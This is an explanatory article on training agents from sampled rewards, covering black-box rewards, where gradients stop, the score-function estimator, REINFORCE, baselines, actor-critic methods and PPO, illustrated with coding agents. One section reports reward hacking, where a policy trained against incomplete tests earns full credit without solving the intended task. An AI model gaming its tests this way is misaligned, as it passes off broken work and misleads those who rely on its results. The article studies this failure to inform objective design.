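# Optimising a black-box reward: why agents learn from sampled feedback, and what that means for specifying their objectives

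## What does end-to-end training need, and what is a black-box reward?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program to act. The program tries something and receives a score, and a training procedure then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method has produced programs that play Go and chess at a world-class level. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calls it a standard stage in training the language models that write software.

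Much of the rest of machine learning is supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. The training procedure can use that answer to calculate which way to move every adjustable number in the model, and how far. It usually can't do this with only a score, because there is no way to calculate backwards from the score to those numbers. People often call such a score a black box. Several separate issues are mixed together in the worry, prompted by this name, that perhaps nobody can properly specify what the agent is for.

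### Training with the right answer in hand

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through a very small one that sorts four-pixel pictures into cat, chicken and dog. For one picture the model computes a raw score for each category, called a logit: 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken, 0.3 for dog. A function called softmax turns the logits $o_j$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

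$$\hat y_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

That gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

Somebody has labelled this picture "chicken". The training procedure compares the probabilities with the label by means of a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct category $c$. Here it is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. Had the label been "dog", it would have been about 2.30. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is

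$$\ell = \log\sum_k e^{o_k} - o_c$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is very simple:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_j} = \hat y_j - y_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The derivative is the predicted probability minus the label. The list of all three derivatives is the gradient, in this case (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). Training steps in the opposite direction, since the aim is to lower the loss. So the chicken logit goes up and the other two go down, cat about twice as far as dog, because the model had wrongly placed about twice as much probability on cat.

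One labelled picture gives the direction and size of the correction for every output, even when the model is wrong. If the label were "dog", the same subtraction would give (0.21, 0.69, −0.90), which includes a strong push towards a category to which the model had given a low probability.

The network computes the logits from its parameters, so the correction has to be passed back through that computation to reach them. The chain rule of calculus makes this possible. If a small change in $x$ changes $q$ at some rate, and a small change in $q$ changes $f$ at some rate, then $x$ changes $f$ at the product of the two rates. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) gives a small example, $f = (x+y)\cdot z$ with $x=-2$, $y=5$ and $z=-4$. The sum $q = x+y$ is 3 and $f$ is −12. Since $f = q\cdot z$, it changes at a rate of −4 as $q$ rises. $q$ rises as fast as $x$ does, so the rate for $x$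 is $-4 \times 1 = -4$. Each operation needs only its own local derivative and the number passed back from the operation after it, which is why the procedure scales to networks with billions of parameters.

Applying this from the loss back to the first layer is called backpropagation, which several people discovered. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described it as repeatedly adjusting weights to shrink the difference between the network's actual output and the desired one. The method therefore requires someone to already have the desired output.

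End-to-end training, in the strict sense, means using the chain rule to compute how the final objective changes with each parameter. This requires every operation between the parameters and the objective to have a derivative that the training procedure can compute. The derivative must also be useful, and one that is zero almost everywhere is no better than a missing one. Classification accuracy is the standard example. A very small change to one weight almost always leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same and the derivative is zero. Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count such flat functions as non-differentiable for practical purposes.

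This is why the chicken example uses cross-entropy. People who train classifiers mostly care about accuracy, but they differentiate cross-entropy because it is smooth and falls as the model improves. So even in this easy case, they optimise a stand-in for what they want. Jaeger and Geiger warn that such stand-ins can lead to solutions that are worse by the measure people care about.

Engineers also use "end to end" more loosely, for a system in which a single network maps raw input to action without hand-built stages in between. For example, a network that plays the video game Pong can take in the 100,800 numbers that make up a screen image and output a probability of moving the paddle up. Reinforcement learning can adjust every weight in that network from the score alone. Researchers routinely train agents end to end in this looser sense, but the training is not end to end in the strict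 sense because no derivative of the score passes back through the game.

### Training with a score

A coding agent is a concrete example of the terms used in reinforcement learning. It is a language model that receives a request to change existing software, reads files, runs commands, edits the code and then stops. Tests it has never seen are then run on the result. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained such an agent on 1,700 tasks the company had built, 1,000 of which were changes to real code repositories.

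The *policy* is the model itself, seen as a mapping from whatever the agent has observed so far to probabilities over what it does next. The *environment* is everything that responds: the repository, the command line, the program that runs the tests. One complete run, from request to final state, is an *episode* or trajectory. The environment returns numbers called *rewards*, and their total over the episode is the *return*, sometimes with later rewards discounted so that they count for less. A coding agent typically gets a single reward at the very end, so its reward and its return are the same number. In symbols, training tries to raise

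$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

the average return $R$ over episodes $\tau$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, produces.

The simplest reward for code is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes this as the conventional choice and compares it with the fraction of tests passed. Mehta and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their agent earned the fraction of requested checks it satisfied, so 3 out of 12 scored 0.25, but failing a single test of existing behaviour reduced the reward to 0, even if it satisfied all 12 checks.

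Suppose the agent submits a program and the all-or-nothing reward is 0. The zero doesn't show which line is wrong, what program would have passed, or how close the attempt came. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests, Mehta and colleagues found that the median failed run of their model before training passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. All-or-nothing scoring would have given that run the same zero as an agent that changed nothing. A fractional reward ranks attempts better, but it is still one number, and a reward of 0.25 doesn't show which checks passed.

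Researchers call a label *instructive* feedback because it indicates the correct answer, whatever answer the model gave. They call a reward *evaluative* feedback because it indicates how good the chosen action was, but not whether it was the best or worst available. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate evaluative feedback with a person searching for mobile phone reception. The signal bar shows how good the reception is where the person is standing, but they can only find out whether another spot is better by walking there. Similarly, a learner with evaluative feedback has to generate its own data by trying actions, including some that turn out worse.

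The picture classifier shows how much information this change of feedback loses. Suppose we hide the label, let the model draw one category at random from its probabilities, and return 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it draws "cat" and scores 0, we know the picture isn't a cat, but not whether it is a chicken or a dog. With the label, we would know which. Barto and Dietterich note that anyone can turn a supervised problem into a reinforcement learning problem this way, though this only makes it harder, and that there is no general way to do the reverse. A score of 0 leaves two candidates when there are three categories, but it leaves nearly all possible programs when the model has to write a computer program.

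### Three things that "black box" can mean

Strictly, a black-box reward can return a value for an episode, but the learner can neither differentiate nor inspect the reward itself. In ordinary use, the phrase can refer to any of three situations, so it helps to ask each time who lacks what.

The optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, may lack a gradient. In the coding example, it gets a number from the test program but no derivative. DS 595's *Learning Through Exploration*, a set of university lecture notes, contrasts this with classification, where the "environment" is only a loss function that the engineer wrote and can differentiate. An agent's environment is "external and opaque". (The environment is one of several obstacles; the random choice of an action is another.) It can be opaque in this sense even when the designer can read every line of the tests, because "pass"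 still has no derivative with respect to the text of a program. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of the speed of a piece of code, which is easy to measure but can't be written as a formula to differentiate because it depends on the physical hardware. Reinforcement learning can still use speed as a reward, since it needs only the measurements.

The agent may not be able to see the reward function. In Barto and Dietterich's definition of the problem, the learning system "is not given R", the reward function, and can only act and observe the resulting reward. In Mehta and colleagues' tasks, the agent reads a specification but never sees the tests for the requested behaviour, which are hidden so that it can't write code to fit the visible cases. They say hidden graders are common in coding environments of this type. The reward needn't be an input to the model. The checks run after the agent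 has stopped, and the training program uses the result to update the agent's parameters.

Whether the agent can see the reward function is independent of whether the optimiser has a gradient. An engineer could leave the test file in the repository for the agent to read, and the optimiser would still have no gradient. The classifier's optimiser has an exact gradient, even though nobody feeds the formula for cross-entropy into the network as an input.

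The designer faces a different kind of problem. They have an *intended objective*, which is what they want the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down. They supply a *proxy reward*, which is the quantity that training computes. The designer may be unable to state the intended objective precisely. Barto and Dietterich observe that for tasks such as playing master-level chess or running a national power grid, people who couldn't do the job well can still score attempts at it. Or the designer may have written the proxy reward and understand every line of it, but still fail to foresee which behaviour it favours. These are separate failures, and a designer can easily have both.

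Software tests show how common the second failure is. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on building training tasks for coding agents, cites earlier findings that larger test suites exposed wrong programs the original suites had missed, and that the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, had accepted incorrect patches. Those tests had gaps even though the people who wrote them could read them. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy trained against such tests can earn full credit without solving the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

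A designer can sometimes write down the entire intended objective even when the gradient is missing and the reward function is hidden from the agent. In Pong, for example, the optimiser gets no derivative through the game, and the network never receives the scoring rule. But if the designer only wants the program to win points, the entire objective is a reward of +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent's paddle, and 0 the rest of the time.

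Black-box rewards can't be the only reason designers struggle to specify what they want, because the same difficulty arises in supervised learning, where the gradient is exact. Nobody can write down what makes a grid of pixels a picture of a chicken, so people label examples and the classifier learns from those. Barto and Dietterich give this inability to write precise specifications as a reason for using machine learning in general, including supervised learning.

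The three could still be connected. An optimiser without a gradient must rely on trial and selection, which may turn up programs that the designer did not foresee. An agent that can't read its tests may form a mistaken guess about them, or none at all. The difficult question is whether these limits make an intended objective harder to specify than it would be if the whole reward function were differentiable and visible.

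## Where does the gradient stop when a model acts?

An agent's parameters affect its reward only through its actions. The parameters determine which action the agent takes, or the probability of each action. The action changes the state of the environment, and the reward depends on the resulting state. If every step had a usable derivative, we could use the chain rule to compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters, as we do for the picture classifier's loss.

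The gradient can sometimes pass from the reward back through the environment to the policy's parameters. Suppose a cart starts at position 0 on a track and gets two pushes, each of which moves it by $\theta$, the policy's only parameter. The reward is $-(x_2-3)^2$, where $x_2$ is the final position, so it is highest when the cart stops at 3. With $\theta = 1$, the cart stops at 2 and earns −1. At that point, the reward increases at a rate of 2 with respect to the final position, which increases at a rate of 2 with respect to $\theta$ because there are two pushes. The gradient is therefore $2\times 2 = 4$, so slightly harder pushes would increase the reward.

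Levy and Ermon (2018), in *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators*, write out the general version. The policy maps the state $x_t$ to an action $\pi_\theta(x_t)$, and the environment maps the state and action to the next state, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$. Let $g_t$ be the rate at which the state $x_t$ changes as $\theta$ changes. The gradient of the return adds up $\frac{\partial r_t}{\partial x}\,g_t$ over the episode, where

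$$g_{t+1} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,g_t + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{d a_t}{d\theta}$$

The parameters affect the next state through both the current state, which depends on earlier actions, and the current action. Calculating the gradient requires derivatives of the policy's action, the environment $f$ and the reward $r$. These are multiplied together, so if one is missing, the others can't make up for it.

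### Three places where the chain can break

The gradient can stop at the **action**. Suppose the cart's controls accept only "left" and "right", and the policy goes right whenever $\theta$ is above 0. Changing $\theta$ from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change the action, so the derivative is zero. At $\theta = 0$ the action jumps, so the derivative doesn't exist. Away from $\theta = 0$, $\frac{d a_t}{d\theta}$ in the equation above is zero at every step, so $g_t$ stays zero for the whole episode, however smooth the environment and the reward are.

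The gradient still stops at the action when the model chooses at random. To go right with probability $p$, a computer can draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and go right if $u < p$. For any fixed $u$, the action is still a step function of $p$. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, note that one can always rewrite a random choice this way, as a function of the parameters and outside noise, but can't always make that function differentiable.

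Ruggero ran into this problem and asked about it in *Backward through Bernoulli sample*, a post on the forum for the machine learning library PyTorch. Ruggero's code turned eight parameters into eight probabilities, drew a 0 or 1 from each, and used the sum of the draws as the loss. Training should have pushed all eight probabilities towards 0, but the gradients came back as "None". The reply explained that sampling from a discrete distribution isn't differentiable, so the software can't pass a gradient back through it.

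**The environment.** Differentiating $f$ requires a formula for how the state changes, or a program that a computer can differentiate. An engineer can send a command to a real robot arm and measure where the arm goes, but the measurement doesn't include a derivative. Even if the environment is fully known, its state may change in jumps. In Pong, moving the paddle slightly usually doesn't affect whether it hits the ball, but occasionally it turns a hit into a miss or a miss into a hit.

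Text generation is an easy case because we already know how the environment works. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the next state as the existing text with the newly sampled token (a word or piece of a word) added to the end.

The gradient can stop at the reward. Sometimes there is no formula for the reward, as when a person grades the result. In other cases there is a formula, but its value moves in steps, as with all-or-nothing or fractional test scores. With twelve checks, for example, a fractional score moves in steps of one twelfth and is flat in between.

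For code, the action and reward problems overlap, because a program can't be changed by the arbitrarily small amounts that calculus requires. *NeuroMAS* (2026), which trains systems of several cooperating language models, uses the all-or-nothing test reward for code, but it explains that the reward can't be differentiated through the tokens because generated text is discrete. That obstacle would remain even if the tests returned a smoothly varying score.

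### The expected reward does have a gradient

The training objective has a gradient even though the reward from a single episode has no useful derivative. The objective is the average reward $J(\theta)$, which is smooth.

For one choice among several actions,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

Here $R(a)$ is just a number attached to each action. It could come from a test suite, a human judge or a lookup table of arbitrary values. Only the probabilities $\pi_\theta(a)$ depend on the parameters, and softmax probabilities change smoothly. For a softmax policy with one logit per action, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient:

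$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi_\theta(a)\,\bigl(R(a) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

Suppose the picture classifier's label is hidden, and it earns a reward of 1 for sampling "chicken" and 0 for anything else. Its probabilities for cat, chicken and dog are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so its average reward is 0.69. The gradient of that average with respect to the three logits is (−0.14, 0.21, −0.07), which means that raising the chicken logit and lowering the other two would increase the average reward. Calculating this gradient requires the reward's values but not its derivative.

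The average action can have a nonzero derivative even though every single draw has a derivative of zero. Under the rule "go right if $u < p$", raising $p$ from 0.50 to 0.51 leaves the action unchanged for 99% of the possible values of $u$ and flips it from left to right for the other 1%. Differentiating draw by draw misses the flips, so averaging those derivatives gives 0. Averaging the actions first, counting right as 1 and left as 0, gives $p$, which has a derivative of 1. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, point out that swapping the average and the derivative isn't valid when the function being averaged is a step.

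The same reasoning applies to the forum example. All eight parameters started at 1, so each draw had a 0.73 probability of being 1, and the average loss was about 5.85. Its derivative with respect to each parameter was about 0.20. The average loss therefore had a usable gradient, but the software couldn't find it by differentiating the draws.

Mei and colleagues also quantify the smoothness of $J$. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gradient predicts the change in $J$ after a step of length $d$ with an error of at most $1.25d^2$, whatever the rewards are in that range. For a step of 0.1, the error is at most 0.0125. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) has a similar result, for any set of rewards, for policies that compute their logits from features of the actions. With a neural network, $J$ is as smooth in the parameters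 as the network's output probabilities are.

A smooth objective can still be hard to optimise. Mei and colleagues describe a choice between three actions with rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the policy picks the best action with probability 0.002 and splits the rest almost evenly, its average reward is 4.002, nearly a point below the maximum, but the gradient's length is only about 0.0024. The gradient is exact and points the right way, but it is tiny because the policy almost never picks the best action.

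For an agent that takes many actions, the sum runs over whole episodes:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

In *COMS 4995 Lecture 14*, Zemel writes the probability of an episode as a product: the probability of the starting state, then of each action given the state, then of each next state given the state and action. The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the action probabilities. The environment's probabilities are constant with respect to $\theta$, so $J$ stays smooth even if the environment is unknown and discontinuous.

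### Why nobody computes it exactly

The exact gradient needs the reward of every possible action sequence. For three categories that means three numbers. For a language model writing an answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible answers is

$$50{,}000^{100} = (5\times 10^4)^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

The exact sum covers every possible 100-token answer, far too many to score. A machine that had scored $10^{18}$ answers per second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than $10^{36}$. The model can compute the probability of any given answer by multiplying 100 token probabilities, but finding each answer's reward requires running the test or asking the judge. In an environment with unknown dynamics, the exact sum would also require the probability of every transition.

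*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to train a translation model on BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. BLEU isn't differentiable, so the paper defines the objective as the average loss over all possible translations, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Its toy example has three candidates, with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5 (lower is better). A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an average loss of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83. The average loss falls smoothly as probability shifts towards the better candidates, so the model can be trained without differentiating BLEU.

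The full sum was impossible to calculate for real sentences, so a sum over a sampled set of candidates replaced it, and 100 samples worked well. Theoretical papers distinguish between these cases. *Small steps no more* (2025) uses "true gradient" when the algorithm has the exact mean reward of every action, not when it has to learn from the actions it samples. Agents are almost always trained on sampled actions.

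### What has to be differentiable

Schulman and colleagues generalised this into a rule for working out which parts of a calculation need derivatives. They draw the calculation as a *stochastic computation graph*, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Input nodes hold values set from outside, including the parameters. Deterministic nodes, drawn as squares, compute a fixed function of the nodes that feed into them. Stochastic nodes, drawn as circles, hold a random draw whose probabilities depend on the nodes that feed into them. Some deterministic nodes are costs, which for an agent are rewards with the sign flipped.

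The differentiability condition covers the arrows leading out from the parameters, as far as the first circle on each path. A square's value must have a derivative with respect to the input each of these arrows carries, but for a circle only the *probability* of the draw must have one. Functions beyond the circle need not be differentiable unless a separate path of squares also leads to them from the parameters.

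In the classifier, the path from the parameters to the logits, the probabilities and the loss passes only through deterministic nodes (squares), so every function on it must be differentiable. Weber and colleagues represent the training example in supervised learning as a random sample from the data. But the parameters don't affect which example is sampled, so the sampling doesn't interrupt the path from the parameters to the loss.

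In an agent, the differentiable path from the parameters stops at the action, because the action is drawn at random. The probability of the action must still be differentiable with respect to the parameters, as it is for an ordinary neural network policy. The next state and the reward come after the draw. Schulman and colleagues describe the action nodes as "blocking" the differentiable path to the rewards, and add that the functions beyond those nodes may be discontinuous or unknown.

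The score-function estimator, the basis of most of the training methods in use, multiplies the gradient of a random draw's log-probability by the costs that come after the draw. It uses only the values of those costs and treats them as constants. If the parameters also affect a cost through deterministic steps alone, as with a penalty on large weights, ordinary backpropagation adds a term for that path.

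We can sometimes draw the same problem in two ways. If the cart's push is $\theta$ plus random noise, we can draw the push as a circle, or draw the noise as an outside input and the push as a square that adds the two. The second drawing gives the gradient a path to the reward, but it requires the environment and the reward to have usable derivatives too. If the only actions are "left" and "right", redrawing doesn't help, because the new square contains the step function "is $u$ less than $p$?".

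### Five cases

Whether the chain breaks, and where, depends on the task. In the table, "holds" means that the link itself does not block the derivative, though another link might.

| Case | Action | Environment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game with known rules | Fails: a move is one item from a list | Fails: known exactly, but positions change in jumps | Fails: known exactly, but only win or no win |
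| Language model scored by a neural reward model | Fails: tokens are discrete | Holds: each token joins the end of the text | Holds: the scorer is a differentiable network |
| Robot in the real world | Holds: forces vary continuously | Fails: the physics can only be sampled | Depends: distance walked is smooth, "picked up the cup" is a step |
| Image generator scored by a neural network | Holds: pixel values vary continuously | No separate environment | Holds: the scorer is a differentiable network |
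| Coding agent | Fails: tokens are discrete | Fails: files and programs change in jumps | Fails: tests pass or fail |

Go shows that the gradient can stop even when no information is hidden. Lecture slides from UBC describe the game as a reinforcement learning problem in which the state is the position of all the pieces, the action is where to put the next one, and the reward is 1 for a win at the end and 0 otherwise. The designer knows all of this, but the gradient still can't pass through any of the three links.

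In the language model row, the reward is a network trained to imitate human ratings. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this reward model the language model's environment. Engineers have the reward model's weights, so they can differentiate its score with respect to the vectors that represent the text. The gradient still stops before it reaches the policy, because the policy chose the text's tokens by a discrete draw.

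Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, work with a model that is continuous until its last step. It starts from random noise and refines vectors for all the words over several steps, then turns them into discrete tokens for a program to mark right or wrong. They identify this final conversion as the only step that blocks the gradient from the reward to the policy.

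For the image generator, the gradient doesn't have to stop anywhere if the model produces pixels through differentiable operations. (A generator that builds pictures from discrete tokens would have the same problem as the language model.) Han and colleagues note that researchers nevertheless commonly train image generators with score-function methods. So training a system with reinforcement learning doesn't prove that its reward couldn't be differentiated.

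An unknown reward is therefore only one of several obstacles. Discrete actions are enough on their own to block direct differentiation, and they do so in three of the five cases. Even if the optimiser had a complete, differentiable formula for the reward in Go or in a coding task, the gradient would still stop at the choice of the next move or token.

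## How does an agent learn from reward values alone?

The exact gradient of the average reward is a sum over every action sequence the agent could produce, which is too many to score. But we can rewrite that sum as an average over the sequences the agent does produce, and estimate the average from a sample.

### Turning the sum into an average

For one choice among several actions, the average reward $J(\theta)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)R(a)$ has the gradient

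$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to all the parameters. This isn't an average yet, because an average weights each term by the probability of its action, and here there is no such weight. The derivative of a logarithm supplies one. Since $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, we can replace $\nabla\pi$ with $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

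$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\bigr]$$

Each term now has the weight $\pi_\theta(a)$, which is how often the policy picks that action anyway. So the training program lets the policy pick an action, observes the reward, and multiplies it by the gradient of the log-probability of that action. The result is the score-function estimator. ("Score" is the statistician's word for $\nabla\log\pi$ and has nothing to do with the reward.)

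One such estimate may be far off, but the estimates average out to the true gradient, so the estimator is *unbiased*. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, prefer unbiased estimators because optimisation methods that use them have convergence guarantees.

We can check this with the picture classifier whose label is hidden. For softmax probabilities, the gradient of $\log\pi(a)$ with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others, minus the probabilities (0.21, 0.69, 0.10). If the model draws "chicken", it earns 1 and the estimate is (−0.21, 0.31, −0.10), the same update that training on the label would have produced. If it draws "cat" or "dog", it earns 0 and the estimate is all zeros, so the model isn't updated. It draws "chicken" 69% of the time, so the average estimate is (−0.14, 0.21, −0.07),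 which is the exact gradient.

### The environment drops out

For a whole episode, the same steps give $\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)]$. The logarithm turns the product of starting-state, action and transition probabilities into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(s_0) + \sum_t \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first and last terms don't contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. Only the policy's own term survives:

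$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Bigl[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

The environment still determines which states come up and what reward the agent earns. But the training program gets both by running the episode, so it never needs the transition probabilities or their derivatives. Lambert goes through this derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, and points out that for such a model, the remaining terms are the gradients of its token log-probabilities.

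*CriticSearch* (2025) shows this in a working system, a language-model agent that writes queries to a search engine and reads the results. The transcript of an episode therefore mixes the model's text with search results. The training program masks out the search results, so gradients pass only through the tokens that the model generated.

Backpropagation still computes $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Programmers usually write the log-probability times the reward as the objective, treat the reward as a constant, and let the software differentiate. The forum user whose gradients were "None" could have trained the eight parameters this way, by differentiating the log-probabilities of the draws instead of the draws themselves.

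Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE. The name is an acronym for the update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In symbols, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r-b)\,e$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $r$ the reward, $b$ a baseline and $e$ the derivative of the log-probability. Williams proved that with the same constant step size for every weight, the average update is exactly $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward. He proved this for single choices and for episodes with one reward at the end. He also pointed out that when rewards arrive along the way, there is probably a better way to assign credit, because an action can only affect the rewards that come after it. Modern versions therefore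 often multiply each action's term by the later rewards only.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put the result in the form now known as the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $d(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ there. Sutton and colleagues emphasise that the gradient has no term for the derivative of $d(s)$, even though changing the parameters also changes which states the agent reaches. $Q$ already includes the value of ending up in better or worse states later.

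### Why the size of the reward shouldn't matter, and does

Suppose an agent chooses between action A, which earns 101, and action B, which earns 100. It has one parameter $\theta$ and picks A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The average reward is $100 + p$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. At $\theta=0$, the agent is equally likely to pick either action, and the derivative is $0.25$.

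The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p = 0.5$ for A and $-p = -0.5$ for B. So a single episode gives one of two estimates:

$$\text{A: } 101\times 0.5 = 50.5 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 100\times(-0.5) = -50$$

These average to 0.25, as they should, but each is about 200 times too large and one has the wrong sign. With a step size of 0.01, sampling A raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.62, and sampling B lowers it to 0.38. Whichever action the agent tries becomes more likely, because both earn a large positive reward and A's is only slightly larger. Williams described this as a biased random walk, and warned that when rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, the agent may settle permanently on the worse action.

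The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 100.5, the two estimates become

$$\text{A: } 0.5\times 0.5 = 0.25 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (-0.5)\times(-0.5) = 0.25$$

Both are now exactly right. The agent learns the same thing whether it tries A and finds it slightly better than usual or tries B and finds it slightly worse.

Subtracting a number from the reward may look like tampering with the objective, but it doesn't bias the gradient. The baseline contributes

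$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a) = b\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total, and the contribution of a constant baseline averages to zero. In the example, that contribution is $100.5\times 0.5$ half the time and $100.5\times(-0.5)$ the other half. The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the sampled action, since otherwise it couldn't be factored out of the sum. However, $b$ can depend on the state, so a hard question can have a lower baseline than an easy one.

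The two estimates agreed exactly partly by luck. Suppose the agent has already learned to pick A with probability 0.9. The average reward is then 100.9 and the true gradient is 0.09. With the average as the baseline, sampling A gives an estimate of 0.01 and sampling B gives 0.81. A baseline of 100.1 would make both 0.09. Williams notes that, in general, the average reward isn't the baseline that minimises the variance of the estimates, but that the best one is harder to estimate. He adds that simulations by Dayan suggested only a slight gain from using it. Most methods since have used some estimate of the average.

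The reward minus the baseline estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better an outcome was than expected. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### A learned baseline

In an episode with many steps, the sensible baseline changes as the episode goes on. The expected reward is higher when a coding agent has just found the bug than when it has just deleted the wrong file. *Actor-critic* methods train a second model, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic learns a value function $V(s)$ that predicts the return from each state.

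Training the critic is close to ordinary supervised learning, because once an episode ends, the training program can compute the return that followed each state. It can then use that return as the target and differentiate the squared error of the critic's prediction.

The simplest use of the critic is to subtract $V(s_t)$ from the return. A more ambitious use is to judge each action by how much the prediction changes:

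$$A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_{t+1})$ is multiplied by a discount factor if later rewards count for less. Say the critic gives a coding agent a 0.3 chance of passing the tests. The agent makes a good edit, and the prediction rises to 0.6. It then breaks something else, and the prediction falls to 0.1. The tests fail, so the reward is 0. The three advantages are +0.3 for the edit, −0.5 for the breakage and −0.1 for the final step. REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.3 would have given all three actions −0.3, making the good edit less likely along with the bad one. Over many episodes, it would still make good edits more likely, but slowly. Williams gave this even spreading of credit and blame as one reason his episodic method was so slow.

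The critic's accuracy matters here because $V(s_{t+1})$ in the formula above stands in for the rest of the episode, so any error in it goes directly into the update. If the critic were used only as a baseline, its errors wouldn't affect the average gradient, because any function of the state cancels out. Sutton and colleagues found conditions under which an approximate critic still gives the exact gradient. The critic's form must match the policy's, and they report in a footnote a remark by Tsitsiklis that only a critic linear in certain features may qualify, which would rule out a large neural network. In 1999 they nevertheless thought a learned value function was essential for rapid learning.

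### PPO: taking several steps on the same data

Running episodes often takes more time or computation than the rest of training, so discarding each batch after one small update is wasteful. But the score-function estimator is an average over the *current* policy's behaviour, and after one update the batch comes from an old policy.

The correction is to weight each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, $\rho = \pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$, and maximise $\rho A$. At the first step, $\rho = 1$ and the gradient is the usual one. In later steps, however, an optimiser can keep raising $\rho A$ by making large changes to the probabilities of a few sampled actions, which one batch is too little evidence to justify.

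Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where "clip" means that values outside the range are set to its nearest end. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the token's advantage is positive. The objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so this token gives the optimiser no further reason to raise it. If the advantage is negative, the objective goes flat once the probability falls below 0.08. The minimum handles the case in which updates for other tokens have moved this one the wrong way. If its advantage is positive but its probability has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still pushes it back up.

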